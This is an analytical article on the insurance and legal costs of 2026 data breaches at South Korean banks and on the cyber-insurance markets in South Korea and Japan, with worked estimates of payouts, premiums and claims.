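The five largest banks had far more data-liability cover than the law required. On 8 October, 서울신문's *700억 보장에도 지급 ‘0원’… 5대 은행 개인정보 배상보험 ‘빈틈’* (2026) reported that they held basic limits of 70 billion won (about $52 million) and had received no payouts from 2022 to July 2026. The 70 billion won is most likely the total for all five banks, an average of 14 billion won each, though the wording could also mean 70 billion won per bank.

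Companies in all industries received 25 payouts in the same period, worth a total of 1.298 billion won. The average payout, about 52 million won, would be enough to give 100,000 won each to about 520 people, whereas single leaks in South Korea have exposed millions of customers.

서울신문 blames the difficulty of proving liability and loss. That is probably a large part of the explanation, but the five banks may also have had few serious leaks in those years, and small claims can fall below a policy's deductible. Lawsuits are also slow, so a leak in 2025 might not lead to a payout until 2028. The figures show that people affected by earlier leaks got almost nothing through this insurance, but they end two months before the Shinhan breach, so they don't show how insurers will treat this autumn's claims.

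### What the Shinhan leak could cost

Shinhan's leak affected 25,729 customers, according to figures released at the hearing (a second report that day gave 25,727 records). The table compares the total payout for 25,729 customers, at three possible awards per customer, with the average cover of 14 billion won. Shinhan's limit may be higher, because the bank had renewed its liability insurance with more cover by mid-September, according to a report published two weeks before the breach.

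| Payment per person | Where the figure comes from | Total for 25,729 people | Share of 14 billion won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 won | Usual court award | 2.57 billion won | 18% |
| 300,000 won | Most that the planned lawsuit may seek | 7.72 billion won | 55% |
| 3 million won | Legal maximum for statutory damages | 77.2 billion won | 551% |

The cover would run out only if a court awarded everyone the legal maximum, and nothing in past awards suggests that one would. If each bank has 70 billion won of cover, paying everyone the usual award would use less than 4 percent of it. Not everyone will sue, either. If one customer in 20 joined the lawsuit and won 100,000 won, Shinhan would owe about 129 million won, less than 1 percent of the average cover. Paying the usual award to everyone affected would take 11.9 million won at KB Kookmin, where 20 of the 119 people were employees, and 8.9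 million won at Hana. Either amount could easily be smaller than the deductible.

A smaller lender could have too little insurance to compensate its customers. The breach at Yegaram, a savings bank, affected about 40,000 people. If all of them received the usual award of 100,000 won, Yegaram would owe about 4 billion won, four times the highest minimum cover required by the privacy law's 2025 rules. Its customers' compensation could therefore depend on whether it bought more than the minimum.

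Later fraud could also cost more than compensation for the leak. If scammers took 20 million won each from one in 100 of Shinhan's affected customers, the 257 victims would lose about 5.1 billion won, twice the cost of paying every affected customer the usual award.

Shinhan's chief executive promised in parliament that the bank would cover such losses, but if it pays customers without requiring proof, its insurer may treat the payments like the vouchers in the online-shop example and refuse to reimburse them. Shinhan can reduce this risk by agreeing on a standard of proof with its insurer before it pays anyone, such as accepting any case where the scammer quoted details found only in the leak. Without such an agreement, the bank has a financial reason to demand strict proof from customers despite its promise.

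### Fines and other costs outside the cover

Customers receive none of the money from fines on banks, which goes to the state. South Korea's amended privacy law took effect on 11 September, less than three weeks before the Shinhan breach, and raised the maximum fine from 3 percent to 10 percent of a company's relevant revenue. *Fines for data breaches set to triple* (Yu, 2026) quotes a bank official who said fines in the trillions of won were now theoretically possible.

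The banks are unlikely to face fines near the higher limit for this autumn's leaks. That limit applies only to companies that leaked data through intent or gross negligence and either did so repeatedly within three years or harmed at least 10 million people. Shinhan's leak affected far fewer people, but a bank with an earlier serious leak could still qualify as a repeat offender. Companies that have consistently invested in data protection can also have their fines reduced by up to 40 percent.

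The privacy law may not apply to every bank, because the Credit Information Act takes priority for credit data. Shinhan therefore reported its leak of loan details to the Financial Supervisory Service, while KB Kookmin reported its leak to the privacy regulator. On 2 October the privacy regulator said it would wait for the supervisor's investigation before deciding whether the amended law applied to Shinhan. Lee Jun-sang, a lawyer at Choisun, had told Yu in June that a wide gap between penalties under the two laws could lead to calls to tighten the Credit Information Act. These cases could create such a gap if one bank faces a much smaller maximum fine than another because of the type of data it lost.

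Fines under the old law were already much larger than insurance payouts. SK Telecom was fined 134.8 billion won, about 1 percent of its sales, according to a rating agency's estimate of similar risks at Lotte Card, reported in Asia Business Daily. That was more than 100 times what all industries together received from data-liability insurance between 2022 and July 2026.

Executives may also be held responsible for the breaches. The supervisor's governor, Lee Chan-jin, told parliament he expected this to be the first hacking case to raise the question of a chief executive's responsibility for internal controls (임, 2026, *이찬진 "은행권 해킹사고, CEO 책임 검토 사안*). Jung said Shinhan's board could consider whether executives should pay damages, depending on the inspection's results, 이데일리 reported. Any damages would probably go to the bank, since its board would be making the claim.

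None of this had seriously hurt the banks by early October. The Fitch analyst Karen Wu had found no material losses but expected penalties, compensation and security spending to follow. She warned that the risks would grow if criminals used the data for phishing by email or text message, Claims Journal reported. Her finding on losses is consistent with how small the 2.57 billion won in the example is next to the banks' income. The five largest banks took in 44.4 trillion won of interest in the first half of 2026, or about 2.57 billion won every 15 minutes.

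Security spending may therefore become the largest of the three costs that Wu listed. In 2025 the five banks and three internet-only banks budgeted 397.8 billion won for information security but spent 274.4 billion, or 69 percent. The unspent 123.4 billion won is 48 times the cost of paying every affected Shinhan customer the usual award. Some of that money may have been for projects that ran late, and more spending would not necessarily have stopped the intruder. But the banks could spend much more on security without a larger budget.

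### Proposals to shift the burden of proof

Lawmakers from both main parties wanted to make it easier for customers to claim compensation. Kim Jae-seop of the opposition People Power Party criticized the banks at the hearing for leaving customers to prove their losses. The next day Han Byung-do called for banks to handle the whole process, from the first report of harm to the investigation and the payment. He promised to review the compensation standards and follow up with legislation so that the burden would not fall on customers.

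The most far-reaching plan predates the attacks. In June, *보이스피싱 배상·출연금 확대… 잇단 규제입법에 금융권 긴장* (서, 2026) reported that parliament was expected to resume work on a bill that would make financial firms compensate victims of voice phishing (phone scams) even when the firms had done nothing wrong. Victims would not have to show that a leak led to the scam, which is otherwise the hardest part of their case.

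The bill worried the financial industry, and some objections to it are reasonable. Customers might take less care if they expect a refund, and a dishonest one could stage a scam with an accomplice. A bank may also have been unable to stop a transfer that the customer insisted on making. The phone company that carried the scammer's call, or the shop that leaked the customer's number, might deserve more of the blame. But customers usually can't recover the money themselves, and requiring banks to refund it gives them a strong reason to use their power to delay suspicious transfers.

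A narrower rule would still require a link between the leak and the scam, but would presume that one exists. If a scammer contacted a Shinhan customer within, say, a year of the leak and used the kinds of data that leaked, the bank would have to pay unless it showed that the scammer got the data elsewhere. It could do so by showing, for example, that the scammer knew things its leak did not contain. But Shinhan, like the customer, would often be unable to trace a phone number through the criminal market, so it would pay for some scams that began with leaks from Coupang or SK Telecom. Lawmakers could reduce that unfairness by limiting the rule to unusual details such as loan limits, or by splitting the cost among all the companies that had lost the same data.

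A general class-action law would help with the smaller claims. One case could cover all 25,729 Shinhan customers, and a bank that now expects a few hundred claims of 100,000 won would have to plan for 2.57 billion won. Customers seeking compensation for later fraud would still have to prove that it was linked to the breach.

None of these changes was close to becoming law in late October. Lawmakers from both parties had proposed bills to make companies more responsible for security and to stop them from hiding breaches, but many were still in committee on 27 October (송, 2026, *금융사·대학 계속 털리는데…보호법은 '국회 계류 중'*). New liability rules usually apply only to events after they take effect, so even a quick vote might not help the customers whose data leaked this autumn.

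## Why South Korean cyber-insurance premiums grew faster than the number of policies

South Korean companies were spending much more on cyber cover, even though data-liability insurance had paid out very little after earlier leaks. From January to September 2026, five large insurers (Samsung Fire & Marine, Hyundai Marine & Fire, DB, KB and Meritz) wrote 52.2 billion won (about $39 million) in direct premiums, up 40 percent from 37.3 billion won a year earlier. The number of policies in force rose only about 4 percent, from 6,302 to 6,546, according to *외형 커진 사이버 보험 '착시효과'⋯보험사·기업, 보장 수요 '엇박자'* (홍, 2026).

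### The rise in premium per policy

Average nine-month premiums per policy in force rose 35 percent, from about 5.9 million won in 2025 to 8.0 million in 2026, while the number of policies grew 3.9 percent. At the 2025 average, the 244 additional policies would have added only 1.4 billion won to total premiums. The total rose by 14.9 billion won, so about nine-tenths of the increase came from the higher average.

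This average only approximates what a company pays, because a policy sold the previous November is still in force but its premium falls outside the nine months. Dividing by new contracts instead (3,527 in 2025 and 3,642 in 2026) gives almost the same rise. Most of these "new" contracts are probably yearly renewals, because the five insurers signed 3,642 of them in nine months but had only 244 more policies than a year earlier.

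An average premium can rise because insurers charge more for the same cover, customers buy higher limits, or more customers choose an expensive kind of policy. The totals don't separate these causes, but sales by product show that the shift to expensive policies contributed heavily to the increase.

### The package policy

The expensive kind is the cyber package, a voluntary policy that combines first-party and liability cover. 정 (2026), in *해킹 공포에 손보사 ‘사이버패키지’ 보험료 43% 급증*, says it can cover damages after a leak of personal data or trade secrets, data recovery, lost profit, extortion payments, and the cost of repairing a company's reputation. 홍 adds regulatory fines. Coverage and limits vary by contract, so a package may not include all of this.

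In the first nine months of 2026, the five insurers signed 255 new package contracts. These contracts made up 7 percent of new contracts but brought in 38.3 billion won, or 73.3 percent of the premiums. The average package brought in about 150 million won (roughly $112,000), compared with about 4 million won (roughly $3,000) for the average of the other new contracts. About 100 average packages would therefore bring in as much as the 14.9 billion won increase in premiums.

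For a closer comparison, the table combines first-half figures from two 파이낸셜뉴스 articles, *AI 타고 고도화된 해킹…상반기 사이버보험료 26% 껑충* (2026) and *사이버보험 26% 늘 때… 배상 보험료는 감소* (2026). The averages and the row for other policies are calculated from the articles' totals.

| January to June, 2025 → 2026 | New contracts | Premium (billion won) | Average premium (million won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary package | 133 → 153 | 16.0 → 23.0 | 120 → 150 |
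| Personal data liability | 2,048 → 2,193 | 4.7 → 4.5 | 2.3 → 2.1 |
| Other cyber policies | 126 → 140 | 4.1 → 3.8 | 33 → 27 |
| **All** | **2,307 → 2,486** | **24.8 → 31.3** | **10.7 → 12.6** |

Premiums from packages rose by 7.0 billion won from a year earlier, while premiums from all other policies fell slightly, leaving the whole market up 6.6 billion. Total premiums therefore mostly measure what a few hundred larger companies choose to spend. Personal data liability insurance, which the law requires many companies to have, made up almost nine in ten new contracts, so the number of policies mostly measures how many companies meet that requirement. Premiums from this insurance fell even as the number of contracts rose.

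An insurance official told 홍 that large companies had bought cover after major firms were hacked, but that there had been no sudden rush of small companies. The official also thought insurers had raised prices because their loss ratios were getting worse. Both explanations fit the first-half figures, which show the number of packages rising 15 percent and the average package premium rising 25 percent.

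SK Telecom bought far more cover after its 2025 leak, raising its limit to 100 billion won, according to 홍 and 김 (2026), in *사이버보험 법정기준 10억… 그 이상 가입하는 기업 20%뿐*. That limit is 100 times the highest minimum in the privacy law. It probably didn't cost 100 times as much as the minimum cover, because huge losses are rarer than small ones, so each extra billion won of cover is less likely to be needed than the one before. An industry official told 홍 and 김 that ten times the cover doesn't cost ten times the premium.

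The market already depended on large buyers in 2022. Slides from Samsung Fire & Marine Insurance show 58 contracts bringing in 18.5 billion won in premiums that year, an average of more than 300 million won each. These figures probably cover only larger voluntary policies, since South Korea had more than 5,000 cyber contracts at the time. The slides also show that insurers had raised rates before, by 25.4 percent in 2021 and 19.8 percent in 2022.

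### The third quarter, and what the fourth could show

Premium growth sped up in the summer. Premiums for July to September rose by about two-thirds, from 12.5 billion won in 2025 to 20.9 billion won in 2026, while the number of new contracts fell from 1,220 to 1,156. The premium figures are the nine-month totals minus the first-half totals.

This subtraction works only if both sets of figures count the same things. Both cover the same five insurers, but a few large customers who signed in July instead of June could still distort the result. The insurers sold 102 packages in the third quarter, or 34 a month, compared with about 26 a month in the first half, while the average package premium stayed at 150 million won.

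The hacks of 2025, which included large ones at SK Telecom, Coupang and the mobile carrier KT, are a likely cause of this growth. Companies can take months to approve a budget, answer an insurer's questions and sign a policy. The October attacks came too late to contribute, as did the Shinhan breach, which happened on 30 September, the last day of the period.

The figures for October to December will be the first that could show how the attacks affected sales, and they won't be complete before January 2027. A large increase may only continue the earlier trend. 정 reports that the five insurers wrote 52.5 billion won in premiums in all of 2025, which leaves 15.2 billion for that year's fourth quarter. They would write about 21 billion won in the fourth quarter of 2026 at the 40 percent growth of the first nine months, or about 25 billion at the third quarter's pace. A fourth-quarter total of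 22 billion won would therefore be a large increase but poor evidence that the attacks led anyone to buy a policy.

Many companies buy annual policies, so a company that renewed in August 2026 may not change its coverage limit until August 2027.

### The $3 million market

The five insurers alone wrote 52.5 billion won in South Korean cyber-insurance premiums in 2025, or about $39 million at the exchange rate used here. Press reports often describe the market as almost nonexistent, and *해킹 터지면 '반짝' 관심⋯사이버 보험 실제 수요는 제자리걸음* (홍, 2026) puts the whole market at about $3 million that year, or 0.004 percent of the world total. That estimate can't be right, because the five insurers' premiums were 13 times as much.

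The number seems to come from a 2024 report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re. The Korea Times' *Korea lags behind global peers in cyber insurance despite wave of hacks* (2026) cites that report as putting the South Korean market at around $3 million, or 0.02 percent of a global total of $15.3 billion. Gallagher Re may have counted only some kinds of policy, which could explain the low figure. The later article assigns the figure to a different year and gives a percentage that is five times too small for it.

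Domestic estimates agree with one another much better. The Korea Fire Insurance Association, an industry body that studies risks and safety, put the whole market at 65.8 billion won in 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korean Cyber Insurance Market at 14% of Japan's*. The same newspaper's *Corporate Cyber Insurance Policies Surpass 7,000 Amid Spate of Hacking Incidents* gives a figure of 80.1 billion won for 2025, based on data from a lawmaker's office. The five insurers' premiums were about 65 percent of the market in both years, and both they and the market total grew by a little over a fifth, which suggests that the two series measure the same thing. On 26 October 박 reported experts' estimates of 60 to 65 billion won a year. That range now looks too low, since the five insurers' premiums alone had nearly reached it by September.

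The lawmaker's data also complicate the view that premiums rose while few companies bought policies. Across the whole market, the number of contracts rose 42 percent in 2025, from 5,406 to 7,683, roughly twice as fast as premiums appear to have grown. The five insurers' figures don't explain the increase. Smaller insurers may have sold many cheap policies, or the industry's method of counting contracts may have changed.

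South Korea still has a small cyber-insurance market for an economy of its size. The association's 2024 estimate for the country was only about 14 percent of Japan's 470 billion won. The Gallagher Re report puts premiums in Singapore, a much smaller economy, at about $39 million, as much as the five South Korean insurers wrote in 2025. South Korea is behind, but by much less than the $3 million figure suggests.

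### Why companies hesitate to buy

In a 2025 survey of 300 information-security staff by the Fire Insurance Association, 67.7 percent knew about cyber insurance, but only 6.9 percent reported having it (홍, 2026, *일상화된 AI 해킹⋯"기업 보안 역량 따라 보험료 차등화해야"*). At most about one in ten of those who knew about it had bought it. The Geneva Association, an insurance research group, cites estimates that around 10 percent of small and medium-sized companies worldwide have cyber insurance. South Korea's rate is therefore low but not extraordinary, as far as two different samples can be compared.

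Experts disagree about what is holding the market back. In August 2026, before the attacks, the association surveyed 110 specialists from insurance, security, finance and universities, and 83.6 percent said companies had too little cover for the risks they faced. Executives' low awareness of the danger was the main obstacle for 66.4 percent, while only 10.0 percent chose the cost of premiums, according to 정 (2026), in *해킹 피해 커지는데 사이버보험은 걸음마…“사고 데이터부터 쌓아야”*. But 홍 reported in October that awareness had improved since the SK Telecom hack and that companies now held back because of price and doubts about the cover's usefulness. Small firms call insurers after each famous breach but then lose interest.

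The experts may underestimate how much cost deters companies from buying cyber insurance. Many of them sell or study insurance, and sellers may prefer to think that customers don't understand their product than that it costs too much. Still, low awareness among executives could explain why a company doesn't buy cyber insurance even when its security staff know about it. In the expert survey, 82.3 percent said that IT departments mostly ran cyber risk management. An IT manager who wants insurance usually needs an executive to approve the money.

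Son Jae-hee, research director at the Korea Insurance Research Institute, told The Korea Times that companies spend on security products and consultants before they consider insurance. Some also prefer to handle an attack quietly. Filing a claim means telling an insurer about the attack, and news of a breach can cost a company more than the repairs.

A company that asks for a quote may find the cover too small. A large hack can cost hundreds of billions of won, but in the Samsung slides, 45 percent of contracts in 2022 had limits of 1.5 billion won or less, and 90 percent had limits of 30 billion won or less. A finance director may reasonably refuse to pay a high premium for cover that a large hack would quickly exhaust. But for many large companies, a policy can still be worth buying for smaller incidents, which happen more often.

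### Why insurers hesitate to sell

Insurers have good reason to keep limits low. If SK Telecom claimed its full 100 billion won of cover, the payout would be almost twice the cyber premium that all five insurers wrote in nine months. Its insurers would need reinsurance for most of that amount, and 홍 reports that South Korean insurers depend heavily on foreign reinsurers. If those reinsurers raise prices or refuse some risks, a local insurer has to charge more, offer less cover, or keep a dangerous share of the risk itself.

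Insurers also have few past losses from which to calculate a price. Suppose an insurer has 50 package policies, each with a 10-billion-won limit, and needs to estimate the yearly chance that a policy will lead to a full payout. If the chance is 1 percent, the expected cost per policy is 100 million won a year. If it is 3 percent, the expected cost is 300 million won, twice the average package premium. Over two years, the insurer would expect one full payout at 1 percent and three at 3 percent. But even at 3 percent, it would see one or none about a fifth of the time. Two years with few losses are therefore weak evidence that the risk is low, and a cautious insurer will charge for the higher risk or reduce the limit.

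More years of data would help only if attacks stay similar. Kim Su-bin, a researcher at the same institute as Son, told 정 that hackers all use different methods and that South Korea has fewer recorded cases of cyberattacks than of other kinds of risk. Losses recorded before AI agents may also be a poor guide to how many companies one attacker can reach now.

Libatique reports in *Korea falls behind on cyber insurance amid surge in attacks* that insurers have been especially careful with limits for losses that begin at a supplier. Companies have reason to want that cover after the attacks on vendors such as Scala and IDC Frontier in Japan. Low limits put off buyers, and with few buyers, insurers collect little premium and claims data, which makes them more cautious.

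### Proposals to widen the market

Kwak Hoon, who leads new business strategy at the Fire Insurance Association, said at a seminar on 17 November that nothing directly linked a company's security to its premium rate. He proposed reworking ISMS-P, South Korea's national certification for information security and privacy, so that insurers could use its results to set rates. A company that passed would pay less, which would give it a financial reason to maintain its security.

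However, Kwak said only about 1,500 companies have the certificate. Even in finance, 뉴스토마토's *2금융 대다수 ISMS-P 인증조차 안 받아* (2026) found that 75 percent of card companies had it, but only 13 percent of insurers and 5.9 percent of consumer lenders known as capital companies. A discount would therefore go mostly to large firms that already spend a lot on security. Certification can also miss a forgotten server, and KB Kookmin lost data despite holding an international privacy certificate. Insurers would learn more from regular scans of a customer's exposed systems, perhaps combined with the certificate.

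Some sellers already combine insurance with security services. In October, the security company SK Shieldus linked insurance to its threat detection and response service for small and medium-sized firms, according to *탐지에서 피해 보상까지...SK쉴더스, 중소기업 보안에 보험 연계* (전, 2026). A small firm may find one monthly service easier to buy than a policy with a long questionnaire. The coverage limit is still worth checking, because insurance that comes with another product can cover very little.

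Kwak also said his association was discussing group policies with major insurers and small firms. Under a group policy, an association or a large manufacturer could arrange one contract for hundreds of members or suppliers, so none would have to negotiate alone. The insurer would save on sales and paperwork and would get claims data from many similar companies. The main problem is accumulation risk, because similar members may share a software supplier and one attack on it could lead to many claims at once. Careful members may also resent paying the same as careless ones. An insurer could reduce both problems by requiring a few basic controls and limiting the total it pays for one event, but the controls would make the cover harder to get and the limit would make it less useful.

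Jung Kwang-min, a professor at POSTECH, argues for relaxing the capital rules that make insurers hold money in case claims far exceed premiums. Jung told Hong that this would help insurers offer risk and security management along with cover. There is a good case for letting insurers run security services, since these may prevent claims. The case for letting them hold less money against cyber policies is much weaker. Regulators have too little loss data to be sure how much is enough, and a bad year could leave an insurer unable to pay claims on its other policies as well.

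The most widely supported proposal is for the state to share the largest losses. In the August survey, 89.4 percent of respondents favored splitting risks that private insurers can't easily cover, such as attacks by foreign governments or the paralysis of infrastructure. The Korea Insurance Research Institute suggests a joint public and private reinsurance scheme. For example, insurers might pay the first 100 billion won of losses from one event and the state most of the rest. Insurers could then offer higher coverage limits without risking insolvency.

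But taxpayers would bear those losses, even at companies that had neglected their security. Many of the experts surveyed also work in industries that would benefit. And a scheme covering attacks by foreign governments would probably not have paid for the leaks at Shinhan or KB Kookmin, where CrowdStrike's evidence pointed to a criminal who wanted money. If the state takes part, it should charge for its share and require basic security in return.

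The surveyed experts gave priority to a system for collecting and sharing data on cyber incidents, which would be less expensive. Companies may resist if the records could embarrass them or be used in customers' lawsuits, so the system's operator would have to remove names. Even then, an insurer in a small market could guess which company had lost 20 million records. The regulator already collects breach reports from financial firms, but to set prices, insurers would also need to know what each breach cost. For the October attacks, nobody will know that until the lawsuits and repairs are finished.

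## What the October surge did to Japanese insurers

Japanese insurers gave their first figures on October's cyber claims at earnings briefings on 19 November. Of the country's three big property-insurance groups, Tokio Marine had received three times its usual number of claim notifications, and Sompo said claims were running at 2.5 times the average for the year to 30 September, according to Claims Journal's *AI-fueled Cyberattacks Drive Claims Surge at Japan Insurers* (2026). The article has no October count for the third group, MS&AD, which owns Mitsui Sumitomo Insurance.

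### What the two figures count

The October figures do not show that Tokio Marine had a worse month than Sompo. Tokio Marine counted notifications, which may never lead to a payment. Sompo spoke of claims, which could mean the same early reports or only the cases in which a customer had asked for money. If customers take several weeks to ask, some of Sompo's October claims came from break-ins in September.

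The baselines differ too. Tokio Marine compared October with "usual", which could mean several things, while Sompo used a twelve-month average. Suppose an insurer's monthly notifications rose steadily from 8 in October 2025 to 13 in September 2026, then jumped to 30 in October. The October total would be 3.75 times that of the previous October, 2.9 times the twelve-month average and 2.3 times the September total. Neither company adjusted its figure for the number of policies it had sold, so part of the increase may come from having more customers.

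Neither figure counts AI-linked attacks separately, although the headline attributes the surge to them. In many of the October breaches, investigators did not yet know whether the intruder had used AI. A single break-in can also produce many notifications, as when an intruder at the IT vendor Scala Communications reached several clients' data. Some companies probably notified their insurers as a precaution after the PHP flaws became public on 21 October.

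A cyber claim can arise without an attack. *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods* (Hinton, 2026) reports that on 12 November a faulty repair to Microsoft's servers cut most users off from their email for 23 hours and 50 minutes. In Japan, the outage covered almost all of Friday 13 November. If Japanese insurers report another high count of claims for November, some of them may come from that outage.

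### One month in a fiscal year

One bad month has a limited effect on a Japanese insurer's annual count, which covers the fiscal year from April to March. If an insurer that normally receives 10 notifications a month received 30 in October alone, its annual total would rise from 120 to 140, an increase of one-sixth. If notifications stayed at 30 a month through March, the total would double to 240. At Sompo's rate of 2.5 times the usual number, the increase would be one-eighth for October alone and three-quarters if the higher rate lasted through March.

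An increase of one-sixth would be slightly smaller than the 20 percent rise in the United States in 2025, when insurers reported more than 56,000 cyber claims. Doubling would be far worse. The actual increase will probably be in between. Notifications are unlikely to have returned to normal on 1 November, because investigators were still finding attackers' servers in mid-November and companies often discover a break-in weeks after it happens.

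### From notifications to cost

Most cyber claims are small compared with the largest ones. *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (Hinton, 2026) cites a Verizon study of 69,683 claims for incidents from 2019 to October 2025. Half of the claims from large companies exceeded about $283,000 (roughly 45 million yen), and the top 2.5 percent exceeded $22 million (roughly 3.5 billion yen), or about 78 times as much. The cost of the October surge therefore depends heavily on whether the extra notifications include a few very large losses.

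Many notifications also lead to no payment. After the Microsoft outage, for example, a company whose policy has a 12-hour waiting period could claim lost profit for at most the remaining 11 hours and 50 minutes. It would also have to prove that the email outage reduced its income, which is much easier for a travel agency that takes bookings by email than for a factory that kept running.

The following example combines these factors, using invented figures. An insurer earns 2.4 billion yen in cyber premiums a year and spends 30 percent of that on commissions, salaries and other expenses. Half of its notifications normally lead to a payment, and the average payment is 20 million yen.

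| Fiscal year | Notifications | Claims costs (million yen) | Loss ratio | Profit or loss (million yen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 120 | 1,200 | 50% | +480 |
| Tripled in October only | 140 | 1,400 | 58% | +280 |
| Tripled in October only, extra claims cost 60 million yen each | 140 | 1,800 | 75% | −120 |
| Tripled from October to December | 180 | 1,800 | 75% | −120 |
| Tripled from October to March, but only a quarter of the extra notifications lead to a payment | 240 | 1,800 | 75% | −120 |
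| Tripled from October to March | 240 | 2,400 | 100% | −720 |

The insurer makes the same loss in three of these years, although it receives 140 notifications in one and 240 in another. In the two years with 140 notifications, whether the insurer makes money depends only on the size of the extra claims.

Policy limits cap what insurers pay on the largest losses. Standard policies in Japan have total limits of between about 100 million yen (roughly $630,000) and several hundred million yen. In August, FinWave Japan reported a Trend Micro survey that put the average ransomware loss at 350 million yen, with operations disrupted for 36 days. A company with a 100-million-yen limit would bear at least 250 million yen of a loss that size itself.

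Compensation for customers can use up a policy's limit even faster. Okasaka and Nussey (2026), in *Japanese Companies Compensate Users as Cyberattacks Buffet Economy*, report that companies were moving to pay users after the attacks. If Daiwa Securities sent a 500-yen voucher for each of its 220,000 exposed records, the vouchers would cost 110 million yen. The same offer would cost the software firm SOURCENEXT, with 22.51 million records, about 11.3 billion yen, far more than a standard policy could pay. Depending on the policy, the insurer might owe nothing for vouchers. If it did owe, it would pay only up to the limit, and SOURCENEXT would pay most of the bill.

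Slow payments can also hide a loss for a while, because the first accounts count unpaid claims only at the amount reserved for them. Suppose the year in the table had ten extra claims of 60 million yen each. If the insurer had paid 100 million yen on them by 31 March and reserved only 200 million, its accounts would show a profit of 180 million yen. If lawsuits later cost another 300 million yen, that profit would become a loss.

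### Will Tokio Marine's forecast hold?

Yoshinari Endo, a managing executive officer at Tokio Marine, said the company expected some effect on its full-year results but that losses should stay within what its initial annual plan assumed. The company expects its cyber business to remain profitable in the year to March 2027.

The first forecast is easy to believe if it refers to the whole group, because Tokio Marine could have a very bad year in cyber insurance and still meet its overall plan. The group earned a net profit of 478.4 billion yen (about $3 billion) from April to September, according to *1st-Half Profit Falls at 2 of 3 Major Japan Nonlife Insurers* (2026). Even 100 claims of 300 million yen each would cost 30 billion yen, about 6 percent of that half-year profit before any tax relief or reinsurance.

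For the same reason, the groups' profits are a poor guide to how their cyber business is doing. Sompo's net profit fell 40.7 percent to 213.8 billion yen, mainly because rising US interest rates reduced the value of its bonds. MS&AD's net profit fell 17.3 percent to 363.7 billion yen, partly because a fall in US rates had given it a large gain a year earlier. It also paid claims for an earthquake in Kumamoto and heavy rain in Chiba. Tokio Marine's profit rose 7.9 percent because it had fewer large fire claims. These results also cover only the period to 30 September, before the October surge.

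The forecast for the cyber business is less certain. In the example above, the insurer can absorb two months of tripled notifications and still make a profit of 80 million yen, but a third month causes a loss. Tokio Marine's margin may be wider or narrower, but it hasn't published the assumptions in its plan, so outsiders can't tell how many extra claims the plan allows for. TrendAI had already recorded more incidents in Japan by the end of September than in all of 2025.

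Endo has better information than any outsider, including the October files and more than two weeks of November data, but he also has a reason to reassure investors. The forecast will probably hold in the accounts for March 2027, because limits are low, October was one month of twelve, and most liability claims will still be held as reserves. It will take much longer to establish whether the policies were profitable. If many customers sue in 2027, the extra cost will appear in later years' results.

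### Tighter terms for riskier clients

Endo said Tokio Marine may cap payouts or tighten coverage terms for some customers, depending on their risk. An insurer could, for instance, keep a policy's overall limit at 300 million yen but pay no more than 50 million for ransomware. On the average ransomware loss in Trend Micro's survey, that would shift 250 million yen from the insurer to the customer. Insurers can also tighten a policy with a larger deductible, a longer waiting period or new exclusions.

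New terms would do little to reduce losses before March, because insurers normally change a policy only when the customer renews it. If an insurer introduced the new terms on 1 December and its renewals were spread evenly over the year, only about a third of its policies would have them by the end of March.

Japanese insurers already charged more to customers with weaker security. Mitsui Sumitomo Insurance's March 2026 seminar presentation, *サイバー保険の活用方法*, gives sample prices for a trucking company, a food manufacturer and a supermarket, each with annual sales of 1 billion yen. The policies pay up to 100 million yen for liability and up to another 100 million for the company's own costs, with no deductible. They cost about 100,000 to 310,000 yen a year, depending on the business. Adding up to 100 million yen of cover for lost profit raises the range to about 480,000 to 640,000 yen.

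In all three examples, the lost-profit cover costs more than the rest of the policy combined. The insurer evidently expects to pay out a lot on it, which makes sense if a ransomware attack can disrupt a business for weeks. A supermarket chain that buys only the cheaper version is covered if its customer list leaks, but not for the sales it loses if its systems stop working.

All of these prices include a 60 percent discount that depends on a security checklist. If the discount applies to the whole premium, a company that doesn't qualify pays two and a half times as much. Sompo Japan similarly offered members of local business associations discounts that could exceed 60 percent if they submitted a completed security checklist (*情報セキュリティサポート保険*, 2025).

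A checklist is cheap, but it relies on the customer's own answers, and South Korea's October inspections showed how little a company may know about its exposed systems. A mistake can be expensive for the insurer, which at 480,000 yen per policy needs the premiums of about 208 customers to pay for one loss of 100 million yen. Insurers therefore have a strong reason to examine a company's systems themselves.

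### More inquiries, but few insured small firms

Companies were seeking more cover while insurers were considering offering some of them less. Junsuke Koike, an executive vice president at Sompo, said the insurer was getting three times its normal number of inquiries about higher limits or extra kinds of cover. Most probably came from existing customers, since a company without a policy has no limit to raise or cover to extend.

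An inquiry may also not lead to a sale, because the customer finds the price too high or the insurer refuses. Companies that have just discovered an old server or a stolen password have more reason than others to ask for a higher limit, so an insurer that accepts every request could end up giving its highest limits to its riskiest customers. This problem, called adverse selection, is one reason for insurers to check security before agreeing to more cover.

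Most smaller Japanese companies have no cyber insurance. When the General Insurance Association of Japan surveyed owners of small and medium-sized businesses in 2025, only 8.8 percent reported having it, according to Claims Journal. The real share could be a little higher if some owners have cyber cover inside a broader business policy and don't know it. A South Korean survey the same year found a similar share, 6.9 percent, although it asked information-security staff.

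Small firms make up most of the known ransomware victims. MS&AD InterRisk Research & Consulting (2026), a consultancy in the same group as Mitsui Sumitomo, cites police figures that put their share at about 66 percent in the first half of 2025. Most victims therefore belong to a group that rarely has insurance. The figure doesn't show that a small company is more likely to be attacked than a large one, because nearly all Japanese companies are small or medium-sized.

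Police received 226 reports of ransomware in 2025, according to FinWave Japan's *損保ジャパンなど3社、サイバー保険契約者へASM提供を12月1日から開始* (2026). If about 150 of those victims were small or medium-sized companies, and they were insured at the same rate as the owners in the survey, only about 13 had a policy and the rest had to pay for everything themselves. Insurers' claims therefore reflect only a small part of the damage, and attacks on small firms could triple without adding much to insurers' costs.

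Yasuko Fukuda, a senior executive officer at MS&AD, said there was "significant room for the market to expand." The uptake figure supports her, but it is less clear whether small firms will buy. Price alone doesn't seem to explain why so few have, at least among those that qualify for the discount. Mitsui Sumitomo's sample premiums range from 0.01 to 0.064 percent of the customer's annual sales, and the cheapest policy costs about $630 a year for a firm with good answers on the checklist. A firm with old systems and nobody in charge of security probably needs the help more, but it would pay more or might not get a policy.

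### Does monitoring prevent losses?

Sompo's new service, SOMPO Cyber Risk Scan, became available on 1 December. It uses TrendAI's software to look for a company's internet-facing systems and their weaknesses from the outside, as an attacker would. Policyholders that agree to the scan get a dashboard with continuously updated results and advice on repairs, and can call a support desk. A company without a policy can have one simple scan before deciding whether to buy.

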